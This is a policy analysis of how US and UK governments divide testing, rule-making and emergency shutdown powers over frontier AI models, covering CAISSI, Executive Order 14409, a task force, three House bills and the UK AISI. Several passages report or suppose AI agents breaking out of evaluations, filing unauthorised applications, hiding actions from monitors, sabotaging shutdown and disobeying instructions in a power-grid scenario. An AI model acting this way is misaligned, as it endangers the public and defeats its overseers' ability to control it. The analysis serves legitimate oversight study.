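Presidential orders, a plan and a task-force charter divide up the US government's work on advanced AI. No single statute does so, and a president can rewrite any of these documents without Congress. Between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, the Trump administration usually added a new body or lead without withdrawing the tasks it had given to an older one, so several assignments overlap.

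### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department's testing centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside the standards agency NIST. Its first mandate was broad. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead* describes an October 2024 presidential memorandum that made the institute the official contact point for AI companies and gave it 180 days to pursue voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memorandum assigned tests for nuclear and radiological dangers to the Energy Department, so assessment was already divided between agencies.

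A month later the institute, a civilian body, began chairing a taskforce on testing AI for national security. According to MeriTalk's *NIST AISI Establishes New Taskforce*, the members included the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects secret government systems. They planned to write tests together and share specialists and equipment.

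In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI remained the industry's main contact in government. Lutnick told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to lead the government's unclassified evaluations of them. This allowed another agency to lead the classified evaluations.

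The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned tasks in assessment, policy and emergency response. CAISI would lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, with help from agencies with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and would examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses. For emergencies, NIST and CAISI would work with industry to add AI to the standards and methods that incident-response teams use. Officials would revise CISA's incident playbooks so that agencies consulted CAISI, and the Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about AI threats.

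The plan's policy work was mainly finding rules to remove. The White House science office would ask businesses which federal regulations hindered AI, and the budget office would work with agencies to revise or repeal them. The plan had a clear lead for assessment and several contributors to emergency response, but it put no single official in charge of an AI emergency. It also gave no office the policy preparation that CNAS later wanted its working group to do.

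The centre's latest name comes from a White House order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new term does not by itself change anyone's duties. The Marine Corps, for example, told its staff that the term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI and does not change the rules on security and procurement, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

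### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which is about cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026 (full text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). One part deals with defending networks and the other with testing the models that might attack them.

The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that speed up the protection of civilian federal systems, and to help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The Treasury had the same deadline to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, which coordinates the search for software flaws, checks reported flaws, and decides which to patch first. The order supplied no new money for this, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an explainer for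 members of Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any in its 2027 fiscal year budget request.

Three departments had 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberspace. A model that meets a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The departments also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, that get the model early to strengthen their defences.

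| Body | Testing and access | Defending networks |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Joint lead; its director has the final say on the threshold, on the most natural reading | Consulted on the clearinghouse |
| Treasury | Joint lead | Leads the clearinghouse |
| CISA | Joint lead; its director advises on the threshold | Issues directives to civilian agencies; consulted on the clearinghouse |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted on the design | No task |

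The order does not mention CAISI. Commerce is consulted only through the director of NIST, one of several officials whom the three leads must consult. For cyber capabilities, this reverses the 2024 arrangement, in which the Commerce institute chaired and the NSA took part. The order did not cancel the Action Plan, however, so two bodies now have a mandate to test frontier models for cyber danger, one mainly in secret and the other mainly in the open.

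The order counts the 30 days of government access back from the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe the period as access before public release. If the trusted partners have the model for some weeks before a general launch, the government sees it earlier than those reports suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order.

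The framework includes a clause stating that nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licences or pre-clearance for new models. The Congressional Research Service says dangerous models could slip through if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. The framework would also not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking.

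The order does not set out a response to bad test results. When a model meets the threshold for coverage, its developer receives an invitation to share it, but nobody has to delay a launch, warn a utility or brief the President if the tests go badly.

The government used export controls rather than the voluntary framework to block Mythos and Fable, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model affects companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework has to consider that an early test might supply the evidence for a compulsory order. Some will still take part because they want the government's help or goodwill, but this risk may discourage the candour that the scheme depends on.

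### Who sets the threshold, and who decides that a model meets it

The order is not fully clear about who sets the threshold for covered models. It directs the three departments to jointly build the benchmarking process and "determine the threshold", but the next sentence reads "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The threshold is the only determination mentioned up to that point, so the natural reading is that the NSA's director sets it. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Pentagon. The Treasury and Commerce are not on that list, even though the Treasury is one of the three leads.

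The order does not name an official to make the second decision, whether a particular model meets the threshold. It provides only that developers may "engage the Federal Government to determine" whether their model qualifies.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists in October 2026, reads the order as giving the NSA's director both decisions. That requires "such a determination" to cover both the threshold and the designation of individual models, which is a strained reading of the sentence. The phrase could instead mean only the designation of individual models, but then the three departments would set the threshold together, and the director would again hold only one of the two powers alone.

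Her worry still applies in a weaker form. On any reading, the NSA takes part in setting the threshold. It also helps to run the classified process, and few other agencies could easily check its work. The director very likely has the main say over individual models too. The framework may settle this point, but outsiders cannot tell. The White House confirmed that it had met the August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use the framework (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

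Liu's main objection is that nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch an error. She proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are non-profit or university laboratories that work under long-term government contracts. She suggests four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in the existing programme for approving cloud services.

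These centres are independent of AI companies but less so of the NSA, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The NSA itself sponsors one of Liu's four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. An assessor in that position can still find a broken test or a misread result, which is most of what Liu asks for, but it is less likely to report that the NSA has set the threshold in the wrong place.

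Liu considers the extra time and money manageable because the centres already have contracts, cleared staff and secure buildings. An extra assessor need not take time from the 30-day access period, because the decision on whether a model is covered comes earlier, while the model is still under development. The order sets no time limit for that decision. A second opinion would not delay a developer that asked for a decision two months before launch, but one that asked in the last week might have to choose between waiting and leaving the voluntary framework.

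The NSA cannot publish a classified threshold, but it could file the threshold and its scoring method with CISA before each test. This would take little effort and would supplement Liu's assessors.

Liu also criticises the choice of trusted partners, for which the order has no published criteria. A water company that was left out while a bank got early access would not know why. She wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This seems the easier half of her proposal, because publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about any model.

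The NSA's other duties could create a conflict of interest that Liu's assessors would not resolve. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The NSA spies on foreign networks and defends American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. The agency may therefore want early access to such a model for reasons that have little to do with public safety. The conflict is milder than the one at the Atomic Energy Commission, because the NSA has no duty to promote the AI industry, but it is a reason to involve someone outside the agency.

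### Two readings of CAISSI's move towards the White House

CAISSI's position weakened during the same months. The Associated Press (AP) reported on 8 November 2026, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, whom AP did not name because they feared reprisals against current staff. The conversations they knew of were still going on, so the arrangement may have changed since or never become firm. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

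CAISI still has a budget of only $10 million a year. Its director was removed in April, the successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also its acting director. CAISI has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that officials close to the President will alter or mute unwelcome results to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others told AP that closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

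The second reading is worth taking seriously, because CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision to block Mythos and Fable. A testing body's independence is of little use if nobody consults it. Decisions could improve if the White House now asks the centre's staff for their findings before deciding.

An informal line to the White House is a poor way to get that benefit, however. Staff who report informally have none of the legal rights proposed for the director of CAISI+, and the White House can stop listening to them at any time. They are also exposed to political pressure, with no fixed-term director to protect them from a political official who dislikes a finding.

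CAISI probably stopped publishing test results before the new arrangement began, so the arrangement cannot simply be blamed for the gap. Congress was asking about the missing results in August, and the request to report to the White House was still recent in November. But without published results, the arrangement is harder to judge, because outsiders cannot compare CAISI's findings with those of the companies or the British AISI and look for signs of softening. Resuming publication, with the dangerous details removed, would be the quickest way for the administration to answer its critics.

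The centre also has a technical problem unrelated to its chain of command. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are harder to test than models that answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told AP that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents act, even in a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes it made along the way. Checking every step takes far more labour, and CAISI has few staff to spare.

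### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it and also became the administration's AI coordinator. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition agency. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy until March, take part as outsiders. The Force answers to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

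POLITICO obtained the charter, and N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of the charter, also lists the NSA and the health department as members. The charter calls for measures to improve the readiness of government and industry, and for a report on AI risks that covers civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the consequences of overregulation. It singles out biological threats and threats to the water supply. The Force's remit is therefore broader than that of the June order, which is confined to cyberattacks. The Force must also review how the government now learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing legal authority.

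The Force adopted the charter at its first meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline for its report, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Counted from that day, the report is due on 12 February 2027. Clayton told CNBC that the group had set up three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael leads the committee on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility.

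The Force also commissioned a study of AI risks from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the council, will lead the study. This is assessment in the broad sense, but press accounts of the charter and the first meeting mention no task for CAISSI. The council can collect evidence from many sources and may produce a good study, but it would need to borrow a testing team to test models.

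Michael's committee has the most concrete job, which is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues" (a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* notes that companies often disclosed break-ins by their agents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

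It is not settled whether companies will have to report. The White House said the Force had discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Two days later, Clayton explained why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited a group of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent a recurrence. The two statements are compatible if reporting can be required under an existing power. Otherwise, the Force will have to ask Congress, although its charter points it towards powers agencies already have.

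The membership complicates voluntary reporting. Michael collects the warnings, and a fellow vice chair is the chairman of the FTC, which Clayton has said would deal with wrongdoing if the Justice Department did not. A company's lawyers will want to know whether a warning sent to one committee will quickly reach the other. On 12 November the Force discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but CNA mentions no similar protection for AI developers. The main law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats was also due to expire in December, two months before the Force's report.

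Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, also run a working group on the White House Accord, the voluntary pledge that six technology companies signed on 29 September. Under the accord, each company sets up internal controls and a team to check them, hires an outside auditor, and has a board committee receive the results. The government does not appoint the auditors, and the accord sets no common testing method. Firms that the developers choose and pay therefore now do part of the assessment. Nguyen and colleagues feared that this arrangement would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies.

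The Force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors may therefore have no agreed minimum to check against for up to a month. This is a small flaw, since they could spend January learning how each company works. A larger flaw is that the administration has not explained how it will check that the companies comply.

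At the same meeting, officials repeated "the government's assessment" that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be right, and the NSA would be well qualified to make it. But CNA's report of the statement names no agency behind the assessment and gives no evidence for it, so a bank that relies on encryption cannot tell how far to trust it.

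### Which jobs have an owner

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Job | Who has it | Separate, merged or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for cyber danger | NSA, Treasury and CISA under the June order; CAISSI under the Action Plan | Separate from policy, but split between a secret process and a civilian one |
| Testing for biological and chemical danger | CAISSI, if developers agree | Separate, with very little money |
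| Testing for loss of control | No agency by name; the science advisers' study covers "model control" | Unclear |
| Preparing rules and powers | Super Intelligence Force | Merged with emergency planning |
| Planning for emergencies | Super Intelligence Force, with CISA's playbooks | Merged with policy |
| Taking charge in an emergency | Depends on the event | Unclear |

Testing is only weakly separated from policy. The NSA runs tests and the Force prepares policy, but the NSA is also a member of the Force. CAISSI is formally a separate unit, but its staff now reportedly answer to the White House as well. No statute protects either arrangement. This does not prove that anyone has distorted a result, but outsiders cannot check the results because the government publishes neither the NSA's threshold nor CAISSI's findings.

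Merging policy with emergency planning is easier to defend. Both jobs require knowing which legal powers exist and who may use them, and a group that includes the Vice President and the Defense Secretary can get that information from any department. But everyone in charge has another full-time job. Clayton runs the intelligence agencies and Kupor runs the personnel system. Drills, contact lists and playbooks need people who work on them all year, and such work stopped quickly at the White House pandemic office when its staff left.

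The clearest gap is the authority to give orders in an emergency. CISA's directives do not bind AI developers, so it could not order a developer to stop an agent running on the developer's own computers. The Commerce Department might use export controls, though it wrote them to keep technology from foreigners. The FTC and the Justice Department act mostly after harm has occurred. Clayton's instructions to Anthropic suggest that in practice a company would hear from him first, and it would probably comply if it wanted good relations with the government. It is unclear who could compel a company that refused, and several bills in Congress are meant to settle that.

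The Force may not last beyond its 120 days, though its charter lets Wiles extend it or transfer its functions to an agency. Moving the reporting system to CISA, which already takes cyber incident reports around the clock, would give the system a permanent staff and move it away from the FTC's chairman. Leaving the system at the Pentagon would keep it under the department whose intelligence agency also tests the models.

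## Who would test, regulate and order shutdowns under the 2026 bills in Congress

The Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026 were a clumsy emergency power. The department imposed them after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

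Three House bills would give officials clearer powers over frontier models, and each puts a different part of the government at the centre.

| Bill | Who tests models | Who writes the rules | Who can order emergency action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody named | CISA | Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA |
| FRONTIER Act | Private assessors with a Commerce licence | A new under secretary of commerce | Commerce secretary |
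| American AI Security Act | NSA | Commerce Department | Nobody, according to press accounts, but the NSA can hold up a release |

A Senate bill would place testing in another agency, the Energy Department. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems.

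None of these bills gives the main testing role to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act came close. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have established the centre in statute and let it certify the private assessors. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation in the Commerce Department (House Science Committee, 2026).

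### Homeland Security and the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, the week OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers it to outside users and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

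CISA would require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. Only the companies would have these controls. As Anadolu Agency points out, a company would carry out any order itself, and officials would then check that it had complied.

The Homeland Security secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

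- unintended behaviour by the model that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut down;
- concealment of the model's capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The loss-of-control category is so broad that, read literally, it could include an AI office assistant that deletes files without being asked. The main safeguard against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the incident, so the secretary might suspend a few accounts and leave the rest of the service running.

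The power applies only after an incident has occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so an official could not use it to act on an alarming test result. Anadolu Agency notes that even the Hugging Face breach might not have triggered the power, because the breach began in an evaluation. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a model that has broken out is no longer in one. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

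The bill may also miss models that a company uses only internally. On a strict reading, it covers only systems that outsiders can use. But in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the danger arises inside the company before any release. CISA might be able to close this gap, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

CISA's many roles are a more serious weakness. It would write the rules, help decide whether an incident had occurred, check the company's compliance and handle the company's first appeal. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement, and no independent assessor would have to confirm the facts. An easy improvement would be to require CAISSI to write a technical opinion within a day of each order, and to include that opinion in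 the report that the secretary must send to Congress.

### Commerce and the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest companies. A developer would have to hire one of these assessors if, over three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the assessor would report to the company and the under secretary at the same time.

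Besides measuring risk, these assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions are "acceptable", which the bill defines as adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This weighing is what the National Research Council calls risk management, and a private firm would do it. The under secretary would approve the firm's methods in advance, but a cleaner division of roles would have the firm estimate the risk and an official who answers to Congress weigh it against the benefits.

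The developer would also choose its own assessor, which again raises the concern about credit-rating agencies. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat that the assessor will lose its licence. An assessor whose approved models turn out to be unsafe can keep its licence only by showing that it reported the problem and that the developer failed to fix it. This is a good incentive, and an important one because the bill protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

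In an emergency, the Commerce secretary, rather than the under secretary, could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The secretary could act before anyone is hurt. The power would also cover models still in development and those a company uses only internally.

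| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for an order | A covered incident has occurred | A catastrophic risk is present or impending |
| Developers covered | Those that meet the cost and revenue thresholds | Any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Duration of an order | No fixed limit | Up to 45 days for a provisional order, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
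| First appeal | To the same secretary within 48 hours, with a decision due in 5 days | To the same secretary within 10 days, with a decision due in 30 days |
| Court review | Federal appeals court in Washington, on a petition within 60 days | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

Under both bills, an order stays in force while the company appeals. The AI Kill Switch Act lets the company go to court sooner, but orders under that act never expire on their own. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could appeal on day 10 and wait until day 40 for an answer, leaving the secretary five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. If the secretary let it lapse, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. The secretary could not then repeat the order without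 materially different facts, but the company could still have lost a main product for six weeks without ordinary court review.

The fines might not deter the largest developers. A company that earns $20 billion a year from a model takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay a fine of $20 million a day and keep the model running. The FRONTIER Act has a lower fine but a stronger deterrent, since anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government could also ask a court to order the company to comply, but that would take time.

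Under the FRONTIER Act, if the secretary has published methods for judging catastrophic risk, a final order must include a technical assessment that applies them. This would make it harder to choose a convenient test after seeing the result. But the bill does not require the secretary to publish any methods, so a secretary could avoid the duty by publishing none.

Its coverage rule has a similar flaw. The under secretary may raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but may not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models will fall outside the law, and only Congress can extend it to them.

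A clause in the FRONTIER Act would make the bill's emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer would then know whose order to obey. The clause might have prevented the June export controls, but officials could have said they were worried about foreign access, not an imminent catastrophe. If Congress passed both bills as they stand, a developer could also argue that a Homeland Security order based on an imminent catastrophic risk is unenforceable, because the AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

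By the autumn, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July text would stop states from placing new duties on developers in areas such as safety audits and incident reporting. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and it would widen the duty to report incidents. Developers whose AI systems do much of the work of building the next models, a process known as recursive self-improvement, would face new disclosure rules and audits. None of the reported changes would alter which official issues emergency orders.

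### The NSA and the American AI Security Act

A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the government test AI models itself. MeriTalk reports that the bill directs the Commerce Department to write regulations in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

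Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is a fair objection to the FRONTIER Act's private assessors, who would need clearances to run tests that use secret weapons data. The argument is less persuasive for biology, where the NSA is not an obvious authority and would probably have to borrow experts from other agencies.

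A developer could generally release a model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The NSA would therefore come close to being the regulator as well as the tester, even though Commerce would write the rules. A recommendation to delay a model by three months depends on how much officials value the model's benefits, which a test cannot determine. Commerce could reduce the NSA's need to make such judgments by writing rules that specify which findings justify which recommendations.

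If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. This stops the NSA from blocking a product by doing nothing, but an understaffed NSA would let untested models through. If six developers each submitted four new or substantially modified models a year, the NSA would have 24 reviews to do. On average, about two would be under way at any time (24 × 30 days ÷ 365 days), or four if every review needed the extension. Launches tend to come in clusters, so the agency would need capacity for more reviews than the average.

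### One incident under each bill

Suppose a developer that meets every bill's thresholds releases a model in the spring. In June, agents that use the model to schedule maintenance for a dozen electricity companies start deleting records of their actions and switching off equipment they were told to leave alone. Short blackouts have caused $30 million in damage but no deaths. On a Monday morning, the developer's engineers work out what is happening and estimate a 5% chance of a blackout that kills more than 50 people.

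The damage is well below the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold, but the agents have hidden their actions from monitoring and disobeyed instructions in critical infrastructure, either of which would justify an order under the Act. The Homeland Security secretary could suspend the electricity companies' accounts that day if the department had been told about the incident. The developer would have 15 days to report it, which is far too long, so the department would more likely hear first from the electricity companies. CISA could demand records from the developer but would depend largely on the developer to explain the model's behaviour.

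Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would find out sooner, because the developer must report a loss of control to the under secretary within 72 hours, in this case by Thursday morning. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The Commerce secretary would then have to decide whether a 5% chance of mass deaths is a "material" risk, a term for which the bill gives no figure. A cautious secretary could issue a provisional order at once, but one who took "material" to mean "likely" could not act.

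The secretary would have better technical evidence than Homeland Security, because the licensed assessor would already have a right to the developer's records, systems and staff. If the assessor concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The bill sets no deadline for reaching that conclusion, but the under secretary could order an immediate assessment. If a smaller frontier developer did not have to hire an assessor, the secretary might have little evidence besides the company's own report.

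The American AI Security Act would probably do little here. The NSA would have examined the model in the spring for its usefulness in cyberattacks and weapons, which would not cover maintenance agents that go wrong. MeriTalk describes no power to withdraw a model after release. The NSA might review the model again only when the developer had a fix ready. If the fix counted as a substantial modification, the review could delay it for up to 60 days while the developer went back to an older model or left the faulty one running. An exemption for urgent repairs would avoid this delay.

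The answers change if the agents do the same thing in a simulated power grid two weeks before launch. Homeland Security could not issue an order, because the incident happened in structured testing. The Commerce secretary could, because the FRONTIER Act covers development, but the risk might not look imminent while the model was still in the laboratory. The NSA would be reviewing the model then and could delay its release, but only if the failure was one of the dangers it was supposed to look for.

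The AI Kill Switch Act is therefore the most useful for an event already under way, and the FRONTIER Act for a danger found before it causes harm. Congress could combine them by keeping the AI Kill Switch Act's list of incidents and adding the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reports and outside assessors. It would also have to choose one secretary to give the orders. The case for Homeland Security is stronger in an attack or a blackout, because CISA already works with the companies that run the infrastructure. Commerce knows the developers better, but it must also promote their business.

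### Where the bills stand

None of these bills appears to have passed either chamber by the start of December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was introduced in July and was still in committee. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees, according to LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Gottheimer and Lawler announced their bill in September but did not introduce it until 10 November, and it went to the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote in September, when House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections.

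Bills that have not become law lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hearings may be easier to get, because the Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most Senate legislation needs 60 votes, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump has dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, and he may veto a law that compels developers to do what his June order left voluntary. To override a veto with every member voting, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

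## The United Kingdom: an evaluator that is not a regulator

The British government's well-funded testing body, AISI, cannot act on its own findings. It tests frontier models and advises ministers, who make the policy. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister, coordinates the response to emergencies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was responsible for both AISI and AI policy until July 2026, when the incoming Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it. The reorganisation moved AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the civil service to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*.

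| Job | Until July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | AISI, in DSIT | AISI, in the Cabinet Office |
| AI strategy and rules | DSIT | AI minister and AI Taskforce, in the Cabinet Office |
| Coordinating emergencies | Cabinet Office, with a lead department | Cabinet Office, with a lead department |
| Technical help in a cyberattack | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | NCSC |

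All three functions are now mainly in one department, although different units carry them out. A warning from AISI no longer has to cross a departmental boundary to reach the people who plan for emergencies. But Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* quotes Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, warning that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The government said in October that AISI was evaluating the latest models, so testing had not stopped.

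### What AISI may do, and with what

DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) presented the institute (AISI) to Parliament in November 2023. Three months later techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade association, noted that AISI is not a regulator and that the developer decides whether to release a model. AISI meant its tests to warn early of possible harm, not to certify a model as safe, and it called itself a "supplementary layer of oversight". For frontier models, the main layer is the developer's own checks, because no British regulator can block a release.

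The government renamed the institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". The ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), emphasised national security and protecting citizens from crime. AISI gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change narrowed the subjects AISI studies but left its legal position the same, and it still has no power over companies.

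AISI has far more money than its American counterpart. In 2025 it advertised a budget of £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that month, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), that AISI employs more than a hundred technical experts. These resources make AISI useful to developers, who get a skilled outside test of their models at no charge.

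Developers choose whether to give AISI access to their models. In 2024 most leading developers had reportedly not given it the early access it wanted. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release. Both models are Anthropic's, so the statement doesn't show whether other developers cooperate.

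AISI can miss models even when developers usually cooperate. If each of six developers independently had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of agreeing to a test of its newest model, AISI would have only a 53% chance of testing all six (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). Refusals are also unlikely to be random, because a developer that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse. The untested models may therefore be the ones AISI most needs to test.

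### Who would lead in an AI emergency

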